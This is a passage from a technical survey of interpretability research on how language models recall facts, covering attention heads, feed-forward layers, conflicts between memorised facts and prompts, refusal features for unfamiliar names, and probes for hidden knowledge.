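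Across all the prompts, subject heads supplied 18% of the correct answer's score, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and feed-forward layers 30%, leaving out several components that lowered the score. Chughtai and colleagues also removed each component's direct contribution and measured the change in the model's loss. The table converts those losses into the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct answer, assuming that they use natural logarithms, as is standard:

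| Contribution removed | "is in the country of" | "plays the sport of" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 51% |
| Subject heads | 17% | 45% |
| Relation heads | 2% | 9% |
| Mixed heads | 9% | 5% |
| Feed-forward layers | 21% | 2% |

Every component matters for the country prompts, but the subject heads hardly matter for the sport prompts. A specification that is right for one relation may therefore give the wrong weights for another. These percentages are also rough, because only seven of the 106 prompts were country prompts and only 15 were sport prompts.

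The researchers removed only the direct contributions because later components often compensate when an earlier one is missing. This is a general problem for experiments that remove components, since a component can matter in normal use even if removing it entirely has little effect.

The additive and three-stage accounts differ on how the model selects the requested attribute. Geva and colleagues think of the last position as querying the subject for that attribute. Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of heads whose attention to the subject depended on the relation in an interpretable way, all concerned with countries. In their account, much of the selection happens when the model adds the contributions together.

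In the larger Pythia-6.9b, however, one relation head favoured basketball for Michael Jordan and football for David Beckham, although it took its information only from the relation's words, "plays the sport of". Earlier attention had already copied information about the player to those words. When the researchers blocked them from attending to the player's name, the head treated all players alike. Subject and relation information may therefore become less clearly separated as models grow.

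### Converting the subject into the answer

Attention doesn't always deliver the finished attribute. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, studied GPT-2 small (117 million parameters) on 225 prompts such as "As we all know, the capital of France is". Two attention heads, in layers 9 and 10, mostly carried the country's name to the last position. After layer 9, the country was more probable than the capital, and the capital overtook it in layer 10.

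The feed-forward part of layer 10 seemed to make the conversion. Its output contained a component that pushed the state away from the country and towards the capital, "Paris", although the output as a whole looked unrelated to either word when the researchers converted it into word scores. Lv and colleagues isolated this component by fitting the layer's output as a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. Within the plane defined by the two words, the constant pointed almost exactly from country to capital, with a cosine similarity of 0.946, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.361 for the layer's whole output.

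This is evidence that the model applies a step like "take a country and return its capital" after the country arrives at the last position. This step is not fully distinct from extraction, because the parameters of the head in layer 9 could already turn some countries into their capitals. A network can apparently look up the capital before, during or after the move to the last position, so stating the mechanism for one fact requires finding out which of these the model does.

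### Suppression in the last layer

The correct answer can also become less probable after the model has retrieved it. In GPT-2 small, the probability of the correct capital dropped sharply in the last two layers. Lv and colleagues traced the drop in the final layer to two causes. Most of the layer's attention heads attended to the first word of the prompt and added common words such as "and" and "a". Its feed-forward part then pushed the state towards an average of all words, weighted by how often they occur. Undoing both effects raised the average probability of the correct capital from 5.53% to 25.93%.

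The researchers call this an anti-overconfidence mechanism and attribute it to how training penalises errors. The penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. Suppose only two words are possible and the word the model ranks first is right 80% of the time. The average penalty is 0.93 if the model gives that word a probability of 99%, but 0.50 if it gives it 80%. Training therefore rewards a model for lowering its confidence to match its accuracy.

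Suppression isn't necessarily a fault, because "The capital of France is" can reasonably continue with "not" or "a", and GPT-2 small often ranked such words above the capital. When the prompt included worked examples, which make it clear that a city should follow, the capital appeared in an earlier layer and was suppressed less in the last layers. This weaker suppression may partly explain why worked examples help elicit facts. For a tester, though, suppression is one way a model can retrieve the right fact and still write something else.

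### Choosing among answers that were true at different times

For some subjects and relations, a model stores several answers. Cristiano Ronaldo played for Real Madrid in 2010 and for Juventus in 2020, so "Cristiano Ronaldo played for" has more than one correct completion. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui investigated how a model uses a year to choose between such answers in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026). They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B with prompts such as "In 2020, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", each preceded by five examples of the same form. They kept only cases in which the model gave the right answers for different years.

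Blocking attention to the year revealed two routes by which information about the year travels, each supported by separate evidence. In the early to middle layers, it moves to the subject's tokens, so that the state at "Ronaldo" comes to favour the club he played for that year. From the middle layers onwards, it also moves directly to the last position.

To test the route through the subject, the researchers copied the state at the last token of the player's name from a run with one year into a run with another. This raised the score of the first year's club, lowered the score of the second year's club, and hardly changed the scores of his other clubs. A general "2020" signal, estimated from other subjects, reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect. The state therefore seems to combine the year with what the model stores about this player.

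For the direct route, transferring only the signal that the last position takes from the year restored between 37% and 49% of the difference between the two clubs' scores. With the feed-forward layers at the last position held fixed, the same transfer restored at most 1%. Attention brings the year to the last position, but the feed-forward layers there are needed to turn it into a preference for one club.

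The effects of the two routes add up, as those of the components in Pythia do. Niwa and colleagues let each route operate alone, then both together. In three of the models, the sum of the separate gains was within 5% of the joint gain, and in the DeepSeek model it was 7% below the joint gain. The subject route's share of the gain depended on the question. It was 64% to 75% for questions about political and other offices, but only 20% to 46% for questions about sports teams.

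The study also bears on the dispute about selection. In every layer of all four models, replacing the relation had a much larger effect on which heads attended to the subject than replacing the year did. The researchers then removed what the most relation-sensitive tenth of the heads took from the subject. This changed the model's top prediction in 52% to 67% of the prompts, compared with 8% to 12% for randomly chosen heads that had contributed a similar amount. So the relation steers what attention takes from the subject, at least in these models, which supports Geva and colleagues. The models are larger than Pythia-2.8b and had worked examples in the prompt, and either difference might explain why Chughtai and colleagues saw so little of this effect.

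Word order should matter too. In "In 2020, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", the year comes before the name, so it can affect the model's internal state at the name. In "Cristiano Ronaldo in 2020 played for", the year comes after the name, so it cannot act through the subject's tokens. If the mechanism is right, a model should rely more on the direct route in the second version, and answers about offices should lose more accuracy than answers about teams. This was not tested, because unusual word order might itself cause errors.

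### Different wordings, different neurons

So far each fact has appeared in only one wording. *Knowledge Localization* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024) compared the *knowledge neurons* found for several wordings of the same fact. These neurons are the individual key-value pairs in feed-forward layers that contribute most to an answer. If a fact has a fixed place in the network, each wording should lead to roughly the same neurons.

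They measured the overlap by dividing the number of neurons found for at least two wordings by the number found for at least one. If three wordings lead to neurons {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {4, 5}, only one of the five neurons, neuron 2, appears more than once, so the score is 0.2. With a fixed threshold, all three methods they tried classified 42% of the facts in GPT-2 as inconsistent, 55% in Llama-2 7B and 77% in Llama-3 8B.

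The researchers' choice of threshold affects the percentages but not the low overlap. Even the facts they classed as consistent had an average overlap of only about 0.16 to 0.25, depending on the model and method. Consistent and inconsistent facts also differed when the researchers set the neurons for one wording to zero in Llama-3 8B. For inconsistent facts, the score for successful erasure was 0.34 on that wording and 0.04 on the others. For consistent facts, the scores were 0.28 and 0.30.

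Chen and colleagues conclude that many facts are tied to the query instead of having a fixed location, a view they call *query localization*. They also found that attention affects which neurons become active. When they weakened the strongest attention scores, the neurons for the current wording became less active, while those for other wordings changed little.

The experiment shows that locating a fact through one prompt may miss much of what produces the same answer to another. It doesn't follow that the model stores a separate copy of the fact for each wording. A neuron can contribute to an answer by processing the phrase "is the mayor of" without storing any information about the person, so two wordings could use different neurons for the relation and still draw on the same enriched representation of the subject.

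### A checklist of internal events

The experiments suggest the following conditions for a model to recall a fact in answer to a direct question about its subject.

| Internal event | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The state at the end of the name identifies the right subject. | The name is ambiguous, or earlier text points to another bearer of it. |
| Early feed-forward layers add the needed attribute to that state. | Training did not attach the attribute to this name, or the state matches the key too weakly. |
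| The relation, and any condition such as a year, reaches the last position. | The wording is unfamiliar, or the condition gets lost among other information. |
| Attention brings over the attribute, or brings over the subject for a later layer to convert. | Attention selects another attribute, or the later layer does not make the conversion. |
| The contributions to the answer add up to more than those to any competing answer. | A related word such as "Rome", or another answer of the right type, has a higher total. |
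| The final layer leaves the answer ahead of ordinary words. | The model continues with "a" or "not". |

These events don't form a chain in which every link must hold. If s꜀(w) is what component c adds to the score of word w, the model's first choice is the answer a when

Σ s꜀(a) > Σ s꜀(b) for every other word b,

with both sums taken over all the components. A strong contribution from one component can make up for a weak one elsewhere. Recall can also fail when every component works as usual, simply because a competitor does slightly better. Text in the prompt that suggests a different answer would add to the competitor's side.

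In the Oasis case, the early layers may add a lot of information at "Oasis" and none at "Boardwalk". Chughtai and colleagues give another reason to expect the reversal curse. These models use separate vectors for a word in the input and the same word in the output, so "Oasis" in a question and "Oasis" as an answer have different representations. The researchers call their evidence on the curse indirect, and did not test reversed questions.

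The right-hand column as a whole is less well supported than the left. Geva and colleagues and Niwa and colleagues analysed only correct answers, and Chughtai and colleagues kept only prompts for which the correct answer was among the ten highest-scoring words. Their experiments show that recall breaks down when one of these events is disabled, but not how often each event fails on its own when a model gets a question wrong.

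### How far the evidence extends

None of these experiments used a model with more than about 8 billion parameters, and all the models were open, since the methods require access to activations. The amount of computation is another obstacle, which Niwa and colleagues estimate at about 150 times that of ordinary prediction per example for their interventions. They leave open whether the two routes exist in models of other sizes.

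The broad outline has held up across several model families. Enrichment of the subject, followed by attention from the last position, appears in GPT-2 and GPT-J, and the 2026 results from four newer models fit it well. The details vary much more, including which components matter for which relation, where the conversion to the answer happens, and how far subject information spreads to other words. These details differed even between the 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameter versions of Pythia, so the same components may not do the same jobs in a model many times larger.

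The prompts were also much simpler than most real questions. Nearly all were short English statements that the model had to complete immediately with a one-word answer. This format suits the experiments because the researchers know exactly where the answer should appear. In a long conversation, the subject may be pages away from the question, or the user may refer to it only as "that place in Rome", so there may be no single name at which enrichment can happen.

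## Answering from memory, from the prompt, or not at all

Real prompts often contain an answer, which may be newer than the model's stored fact or false. Even when the model retrieves the stored fact, it may give the prompt's answer instead or, if it was trained as an assistant, decline to answer.

Neither memory nor the prompt should always take priority. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, give the example of football's world champions. A model trained before the 2026 World Cup final has stored Argentina as the champions, so a user who tells it that Spain won that final wants it to answer from the prompt. But an attacker who hides a false statement in a web page that the model will read also wants it to answer from the prompt.

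### When the prompt contradicts a stored fact

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, gave models two-sentence prompts that contradicted a memorised fact. For example, a prompt stated that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for the capital of Poland. "Warsaw" counted as the memorised answer and "London" as the in-context answer. They tested GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on nearly 63,000 such prompts, made by pairing 248 countries with one another's capitals. Pythia's training data is public, so they could also count how often each name occurs in its 210 million documents.

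The models gave the memorised answer more often for countries that occur often in the data. They were also less likely to adopt a false capital if that capital was common, so they adopted Beijing less often than Palikir, the capital of Micronesia. This second effect is less obvious, because a common word should if anything be easier to produce. Perhaps the models associate Beijing so strongly with China that they are less likely to name it as the capital of Poland. Larger models gave the memorised answer more often than smaller ones, at first only for the most common countries and then, as model size increased, for rarer ones too.

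Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the test on 31 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families, ranging from 124 million to 32 billion parameters, and added five other relations. The rank correlation between a model's size and its share of memorised answers was still positive, at 0.48 for capitals and about 0.8 for athletes' sports, book authors and company founders. But among the Pythia models, larger ones tended to give fewer memorised answers about company headquarters.

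Part of the size effect comes from which facts the models have stored, rather than how they resolve a conflict between memory and the prompt. The GPT-2 models and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters recalled none of the book authors, even without a false statement in the prompt. When one of these models repeats a false author from the prompt, it has no correct answer stored to use instead. But models with at least 1.4 billion parameters recalled at least 85% of the capitals when the prompt didn't contradict them, so in those cases the false prompt did conflict with a stored fact.

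The effect of a country's frequency was less general. By Fouilhé and colleagues' criterion, 17 of the 31 models showed it. The table gives the share of memorised answers for a few of them:

| Model | Rarest tenth of countries | Most common tenth |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 8.8% | 5.8% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 10.8% | 67.1% |
| Pythia-12b | 10.9% | 74.5% |
| Qwen3-Base-4B | 2.0% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3-Base-14B | 25.3% | 24.0% |
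| Qwen3-14B | 2.4% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.4% | 9.3% |

Fouilhé and colleagues offer two explanations for the exceptions. The Qwen3 models trained on 36 trillion tokens, against 300 billion for Pythia, and may have stored facts about even rarely mentioned countries so firmly that frequency no longer matters. Or the word counts, which came from a general collection of web pages, news and Wikipedia, may not match Qwen's private training data. Qwen3-14B may be an exception simply because it gave the memorised answer so rarely under this wording that frequency could hardly change the rate. That can't explain Qwen3-Base-14B, which gave the memorised answer about a quarter of the time whatever the country. The finding about common false capitals still rests on the 2023 study, because Fouilhé and colleagues retested only the frequency of the country.

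Post-training had large effects in both directions. Averaged over the six relations, it lowered the share of memorised answers by 12.7 percentage points in Qwen3 and raised it by 20.9 points in the Instruct version of Ministral-3, while the share in the Reasoning version was 5.0 points lower. For book authors, it lowered the share by 59.8 points in Qwen3-8B and raised it by 61.6 points in the 8-billion-parameter Ministral-3 Instruct. Every model received the same raw text, without the chat formatting that post-trained models normally get, and had ten tokens to answer. This kept the comparison even, but the reasoning models didn't have enough tokens to reason before answering.

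The wording of the question mattered most. After the same false statement, Qwen3-14B favoured the memorised capital in 0.0% of cases when the prompt continued in the form "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:", in 71.0% when it continued "The capital of Poland is", and in 95.0% when it continued "Of course, the capital of Poland is". In the Pythia models, the range across five wordings grew with model size, from 22.6 points in the smallest to 89.8 points in the largest. Fouilhé and colleagues say it is unclear which features of language are responsible. A plausible guess is that the question-and-answer form resembles a reading exercise, in which the passage supplies the answer, whereas "of course" tends to introduce common knowledge.

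Text unrelated to capitals can also change the outcome. Inserting a 128-token passage about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised Pythia-2.8b's rate of in-context answers from 29% to 93%. The rate was only 41% when the same passage came *before* the false statement, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models simply favour whatever they read last. The effect was inconsistent outside the Pythia family, and the passage reduced in-context answers by 38.8 percentage points in one Ministral-3 model. A fluent passage that elaborated on the false claim had a more consistent effect, raising in-context answers in all 31 models.

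Small models may copy a city named in the prompt regardless of what the sentence means. When the prompt stated that a city was *not* the capital, Pythia-12b's preference for that city fell from 51% to 9%, but Pythia-160m still preferred it 97% of the time.

Knowing the model and the fact is therefore not enough to predict an answer. The fact's frequency and the model's size help when the wording stays the same, but a change of wording can outweigh both, so an input-output condition for this conflict has to specify the whole prompt.

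### Memory heads and context heads

Yu and colleagues also looked for the components that settle the conflict. For every attention head h, they calculated

dₕ = sₕ(Warsaw) − sₕ(London),

where sₕ is what the head directly adds to a word's score. A head with a positive dₕ favours the memorised answer, and one with a negative dₕ favours the in-context answer. Pythia-1.4b has 384 heads. Using 200 prompts, half of which the model had answered from memory and half from the context, the researchers picked one *memory head*, in layer 15, and one *in-context head*, in layer 19. They then multiplied each head's output by a factor while the model ran.

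Before any intervention, Pythia-1.4b gave the in-context answer to 26% of prompts and the memorised answer to 43%. The rest of its answers named neither city. Multiplying the memory head's output by −0.7 raised in-context answers to 86.2% and lowered memorised answers to 4%. The other interventions had much smaller effects. Strengthening the memory head raised memorised answers only to 50%. Strengthening the in-context head raised in-context answers by about 12 points and lowered memorised answers by about 20.

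Multiplying the memory head's contribution by a negative factor does more than switch the head off. Suppose Warsaw scores 10, of which the memory head supplies 3, and London scores 6. Removing the head leaves Warsaw ahead by 7 to 6. Multiplying its contribution by −0.7 turns +3 into −2.1, which lowers Warsaw to 4.9 and lets London win. The headline result therefore shows that this one head can control the answer, but not that it normally decides it.

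Yu and colleagues suggest that the memorised answer is harder to promote than the in-context one because the feed-forward layers hold much of the stored information. A stronger attention head can still only bring over what those layers have made available, whereas it can copy an in-context answer directly from the text.

"Memory head" may also be too general a name. When the researchers converted the head's strongest output directions into words, many were geographical. They then tried the same head and factor on statements about other subjects, such as that Google developed the Apple A5 chip. Memorised and in-context answers both became less common, and the model gave more answers that were neither. The head seems to supply facts about places, like the specialised heads that Chughtai and colleagues found, rather than represent a preference for memory over the prompt.

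Later work has revised the division into two kinds of head. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) reports heads that contribute to both the memorised and the in-context answer at the same time, and argues that ordinary training encourages such heads to form. Fouilhé and colleagues, summarising that work, add that a head can switch from supporting one answer to supporting the other when the degree of conflict changes slightly, and that the combined effect of several interventions isn't always the sum of their separate effects.

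A head's classification could change with the prompt. If a head adds 3 to Warsaw and 2 to London, dₕ is +1 and the head counts as a memory head. If a more emphatic false statement makes it add 4 to London, dₕ becomes −1 and the head counts as a context head, even though it still adds 3 to Warsaw, the stored answer. Scaling it up would now favor London, so someone who chose the head on the first kind of prompt and used it on the second would get the opposite of the intended effect.

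The evidence for the broad location is more consistent. Fouilhé and colleagues converted the state at the last position into word scores after every layer. In all the model families, the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network. Both heads that Yu and colleagues chose in Pythia-1.4b are in that half.

For this conflict, Yu and colleagues found the behavioural rule first. They established the frequency effects by counting answers, then used the heads to explain and change them. Turning the memory head down made the frequency effects disappear, but only 4% of answers were then memorised, so the effects had little room to show. Knowing the mechanism made it possible to change the answer without changing the prompt, at least for capitals. It did not reveal that adding "of course" could reverse a model's answers. Fouilhé and colleagues discovered that by varying the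 prompts, and no one has yet explained it in terms of the heads.

### Declining by default

A model that has no answer can say so or make one up. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for what determines this inside Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they excluded the rest.

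These labels depend on recall, as Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge. The features they found therefore track whether a model can recall facts about a name, not whether it stores any.

The researchers used sparse autoencoders to break down the model's state at the last token of each name, then gave every feature a score:

separation = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it.

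The researchers scored each known-name feature by subtracting the share of unknown names it responds to from the share of known names, so a feature that responds to 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones scores 0.85. They reversed the subtraction for features that mark unknown names. They then ranked features by their lowest score across the four categories, to find ones that work for any kind of name. The best ones were in the middle layers. In the 2-billion-parameter model, one feature responds to "Michael Jordan", *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine", and another to "Michael Joordan", *20 Angry Men* and "Turquoise Submarine". The researchers also tested 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, and the unknown-name features were more active on them.

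The team then added these features to the state of the chat version of the model, which Google had trained to decline when it lacks information. When they added the unknown-name feature, the smaller model declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. It also declined a question about a famous basketball player that it could otherwise answer. The unmodified model declined a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but it invented an answer when the team added the known-name feature.

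The added vectors were about twice as long as the state they were added to, which is a very large intervention. In a gentler experiment that supports the same conclusion, the researchers altered the model's weights so that no component could write in the unknown-name direction, and refusals became much rarer. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

The features affect retrieval as well as the decision to decline. Heads that extract attributes normally attend more to a known name than to an unknown one. Adding the unknown-name feature reduced that attention even when the name was famous, and adding the known-name feature increased it. So the signal that causes a false refusal of this kind may also make the model less likely to retrieve the fact it declines to give. In the philosophers' terms, the signal still looks like a mask, because the parameters are unchanged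 and the model can retrieve the fact again once the signal is gone.

In 2025 Anthropic reported a related mechanism in one of its Claude models, which declines to answer by default and answers only when something inhibits that default. According to *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a forum post that builds on both studies, the model was Claude 3.5 Haiku and the inhibition came from features for known names. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* describes an experiment in which Claude declined a question about Michael Batkin, a person the researchers had made up, but began to invent an answer once they injected signals of familiarity.

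In Claude, familiarity appears to switch refusal off, whereas in Gemma, refusal seems to depend more on unfamiliarity. Adding Gemma's known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, while adding or removing the unknown-name direction had large effects. Both arrangements lead to an answer when a name is clearly familiar and a refusal when it is clearly unfamiliar, so testing only such names can't distinguish them. When neither signal is active, the Claude arrangement should lead to a refusal and the Gemma one to an answer.

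In both, the signal concerns the name, while the user is asking for a particular fact. If the decision depends on the name alone, there are four possible outcomes:

| | The model can retrieve the fact | The model cannot retrieve the fact |
|---|---|---|
| **The name registers as familiar** | Correct answer | Invented answer |
| **The name registers as unfamiliar** | False refusal | Justified refusal |

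The top right cell is the most worrying. Oasis is a very familiar name, so a model asked who worked the lights at the band's first gig may produce a name even if it stores nothing about the lights. The forum post reports that Gemma 2 2B, asked in Arabic about the Eiffel Tower, another familiar subject, confidently gave Dubai instead of Paris. Steering with the features for known names worked on this wrong answer too.

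Real models probably use more than the name. In the chat version of an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, Ferrando and colleagues found another feature that was active just before the answer and differed between right and wrong answers. On ordinary text, it is active on phrases such as "remains under investigation". Comparing the feature's strength for a random right answer and a random wrong one would identify the wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model had answered all of these questions instead of declining, so either it didn't use this signal or the signal was too weak to stop it. The researchers did not intervene on the feature to test which.

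Asking the model directly doesn't help much either. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew a name, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. Adding the features shifted the answer in the expected direction, but only slightly when they added the known-name feature to unknown names.

Long before anyone identified these features, developers had seen models both invent answers and refuse to answer, and had trained them to decline when they lacked the information. That rough rule did not specify what determines whether a model declines in practice. The mechanism suggested a more specific rule, that the decision depends more on how familiar the name is than on whether the fact is available. Anyone can test this from outside the model by asking obscure questions about famous people and easy questions about obscure ones. A tester who thought to compare *12 Angry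 Men* with *20 Angry Men* could have found the same rule this way, though the features gave a reason to make the comparison.

### What is true and what somebody believes

A prompt can contain a false answer that the model should use for one question and ignore for another. In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) use the example of the 2026 World Cup final, which took place in New Jersey. If the prompt states that James believes the final is in Los Angeles, the model should answer "New Jersey" when asked where the final really is and "Los Angeles" when asked where James thinks it is.

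MECHANIST is a system of AI agents, run on Claude Opus 4.7, that proposes hypotheses about models and tests them by experiment. Its work here starts from a behavioural finding by Suzgun and colleagues, who reported in November 2025 that language models can't reliably separate belief from knowledge and fact. The agents tested three kinds of question: the fact alone, the fact after a statement that somebody believes something false, and what that person believes. The open models in the first three rows of the table had to give the right completion a higher probability than the wrong one.

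| Model | Fact alone | Fact after a false belief | The person's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 93% | 79% | 83% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 96% | 99% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 95% | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% | 69% |

The last three models took a harder multiple-choice version, limited to facts they had already answered correctly, so their scores aren't comparable with the others. They keep to the facts when someone else is wrong and often fail to report what that person thinks, which accounts for almost all their errors on this version.

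To find the heads responsible, the agents measured how strongly each head's parameters affected the score of the right answer to each kind of question. They excluded heads that were also important for plain facts. In Pythia-1B this left one head in layer 4 for questions about the person's belief, and three heads in layers 7, 9 and 12 for questions about the fact after a false belief. Setting the layer 4 head's output to zero cut accuracy on the person's belief from 86% to 34%, while accuracy on the fact was still 71%. Zeroing the other three cut accuracy on the fact from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on the person's belief to 100%. The model's general ability to predict text hardly changed.

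With two possible completions, a model that had only lost the information would score about 50%. Scores of 34% and 21% mean that, without the three heads, the model usually placed the final where James believed it to be, even when the question asked about reality. The rise to 100% fits this too, since those heads had pushed the model towards the fact even when the question was about James. The two tendencies compete, as memory and prompt do in the Poland example, and the words "in reality" or "James thinks" affect which answer the model gives.

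Wang and colleagues call this a mechanism theory of belief, which seems too ambitious. The prompt contains the statement that James believes the final is in Los Angeles and ends with "James thinks the final is held in", which the model has to complete. An attention head that copies what followed a similar phrase would do well on this without representing anyone's beliefs. The order of development is consistent with copying, because Pythia-1B could output the stated belief early in training and learned to recover the fact later and more gradually. A better test would require the model to infer the belief, for instance from James having bought a plane ticket to Los Angeles for the day of the final.

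The heads are also less distinct in larger models. In Pythia-2.8B and OLMo-7B, another open model, recovering the fact depended on a group of 25 heads instead of three. There is only behavioural evidence for the closed models, so nobody can say whether their failures to report a belief have the same cause.

The behavioural finding, from 2025, came first here as well. The mechanism then explained why the two kinds of error are linked, because weakening the heads that protect the fact makes the model better at reporting the belief. The agents also used the mechanism to raise accuracy in all three Pythia models they tried, by training a small classifier to recognise the kind of question and strengthening the matching heads.

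## Facts a model holds but does not produce

A model can also write a wrong answer when nothing in the prompt suggests one. To show that it stores the right answer anyway, researchers need evidence beyond its response to that question. They have looked for this evidence in the model's activations, in how it completes the passage it probably learned the fact from, and in what it writes after receiving the first part of the answer. Researchers have found a large gap between what models store and what they state with all of these methods, but each method can overestimate the gap.

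### Ranking answers with a probe

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones. Take a question q with a set A of correct answers, such as "Paris" and "the city of Paris", and a set W of plausible wrong ones. If S is a method of scoring answers, then

K = (number of pairs with S(q, a) > S(q, w)) / (|A| × |W|),

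where each pair contains one correct answer a and one wrong answer w. The score can come from the model's outputs, such as the probability that it writes the answer, or the probability that it says "True" when someone asks whether the answer is correct. It can also come from a probe on the model's internal states. A model has *hidden knowledge* if the probe gives a clearly higher average K than every score based on outputs.

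One of their examples asks which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma 2 9B gave these scores:

| Candidate answer | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
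| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **Pairs ranked correctly** | **3 of 8** | **5 of 8** | **8 of 8** |

The probe ranks the two correct answers highest, although it gives "Volvo" only an 8% chance of being correct. K depends only on the order of the scores.

The study tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from the model being tested, had a language model grade them, and added the correct answer if it was missing. They trained the probe on questions about other facts so that it could not memorise the test answers. The model answered most of these training questions correctly.

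The probe beat every output-based score for all three models and all four relations. Its average relative gap over the best output-based score was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. With a 40% gap, if the best score ranked 50% of the pairs correctly, the probe would rank 70% correctly. The best output-based score was always the probability of "True", so the models could often recognise answers that they were unlikely to write. Llama's gap would have been considerably larger if the researchers had compared the probe only with the probability of writing each answer.

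In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate, though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The model might still be able to produce these answers, since an answer with a probability of 0.1% per attempt has a 37% chance of not appearing in 1,000 attempts. The researchers also used only one wording of each question. Calderon and colleagues suggest that, in the right context, a model would produce some of the knowledge that seems accessible only from its internals.

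When the model always took the most probable next token, its accuracy was 21.2%. Letting the probe choose among the 1,000 answers raised accuracy to 23.7%, and adding the correct answer to the candidates raised it to 32.0%. The model's own samples contained a correct answer for 44.3% of the questions, so the probe missed many correct answers that were available. K can therefore be high even when the probe often chooses the wrong answer, because a single wrong candidate ranked first is enough to cause an error.

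### Whether the probe adds information

A probe trained on thousands of answers may learn what correct answers usually look like. For example, a product's name often contains its manufacturer's name, as in "Volvo B58", so a probe that learned this pattern could rank "Volvo Buses" first even if the model stored nothing about the bus. The probe might also respond to differences in form, because the researchers took the correct answers they added from a database and the wrong ones from the model's random samples. Comparing answers to the same question prevents the probe from succeeding just by recognising easy questions, but it doesn't rule out these shortcuts.

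*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) finds that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the model's output scores. In a controlled test of whether answers were valid, ranking them by the difference between a model's scores for "yes" and "no" achieved 0.887 to 0.980, where 1 is a perfect ranking. An internal probe improved this result by 0.076 for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and by only 0.008 for one with 8 billion.

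The models' verdicts were unreliable mainly because their threshold was in the wrong place. If "yes" outscores "no" by 5 points for a valid answer and by 3 points for an invalid one, the model outputs "yes" for both, even though it scores the valid answer higher. Subtracting 4 from both differences corrects the second verdict without changing the first.

A misplaced threshold can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because subtracting the same amount from every score doesn't change their order, and therefore doesn't change K. A stronger objection comes from another result in the 2026 paper. When models had to generate answers, a simple predictor that used ten surface features of each answer did at least as well as the probes on new kinds of data. It would be useful to know how well such a predictor ranks the candidates in *Inside-Out*.

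Another check is whether the probe needs activations from the model being studied. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) compares predictors based on a model's own internal states with the best predictors from outside it. It cites earlier work in which predictors trained on past answers from several models did about as well as probes made for one model. If a probe on Llama's activations ranked Gemma's candidate answers as well as a probe on Gemma's own activations, the Gemma probe's success would be weak evidence of what Gemma in particular stores.

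Probes are also more accurate than models' own answers on some multiple-choice tests. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained one probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model would choose. For Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the first probe was consistently more accurate than the model. This shows that the gap doesn't depend on the model having to write out the answer. However, the probe was again trained on correct answers in a way that the model was not.

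*LUMOS* (2026) points out that studies of outputs and studies of internal states rarely check what the model saw in training. For the Volvo question, finding the manufacturer in Gemma's training text would make it more plausible that Gemma had stored the fact, while not finding it would suggest that the probe or the model had inferred the answer from the name.

### Sorting facts by behaviour

Calderon and colleagues use only the models' answers, which avoids the problem of what a probe adds. Their benchmark, *WikiProfile*, contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions about each. Two are the encoding questions, which supply the original passage. Four are the knowledge questions, with two wordings in each direction, and the other four are multiple-choice versions of those. They tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI, with and without thinking, and sampled eight answers to each question.

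One pass is enough to count as encoding a fact, while knowing it takes all four. The researchers combine the results into five profiles, shown here as percentages of the facts:

| Profile | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded, and known without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Encoded, but known only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Encoded, but not known even with thinking | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
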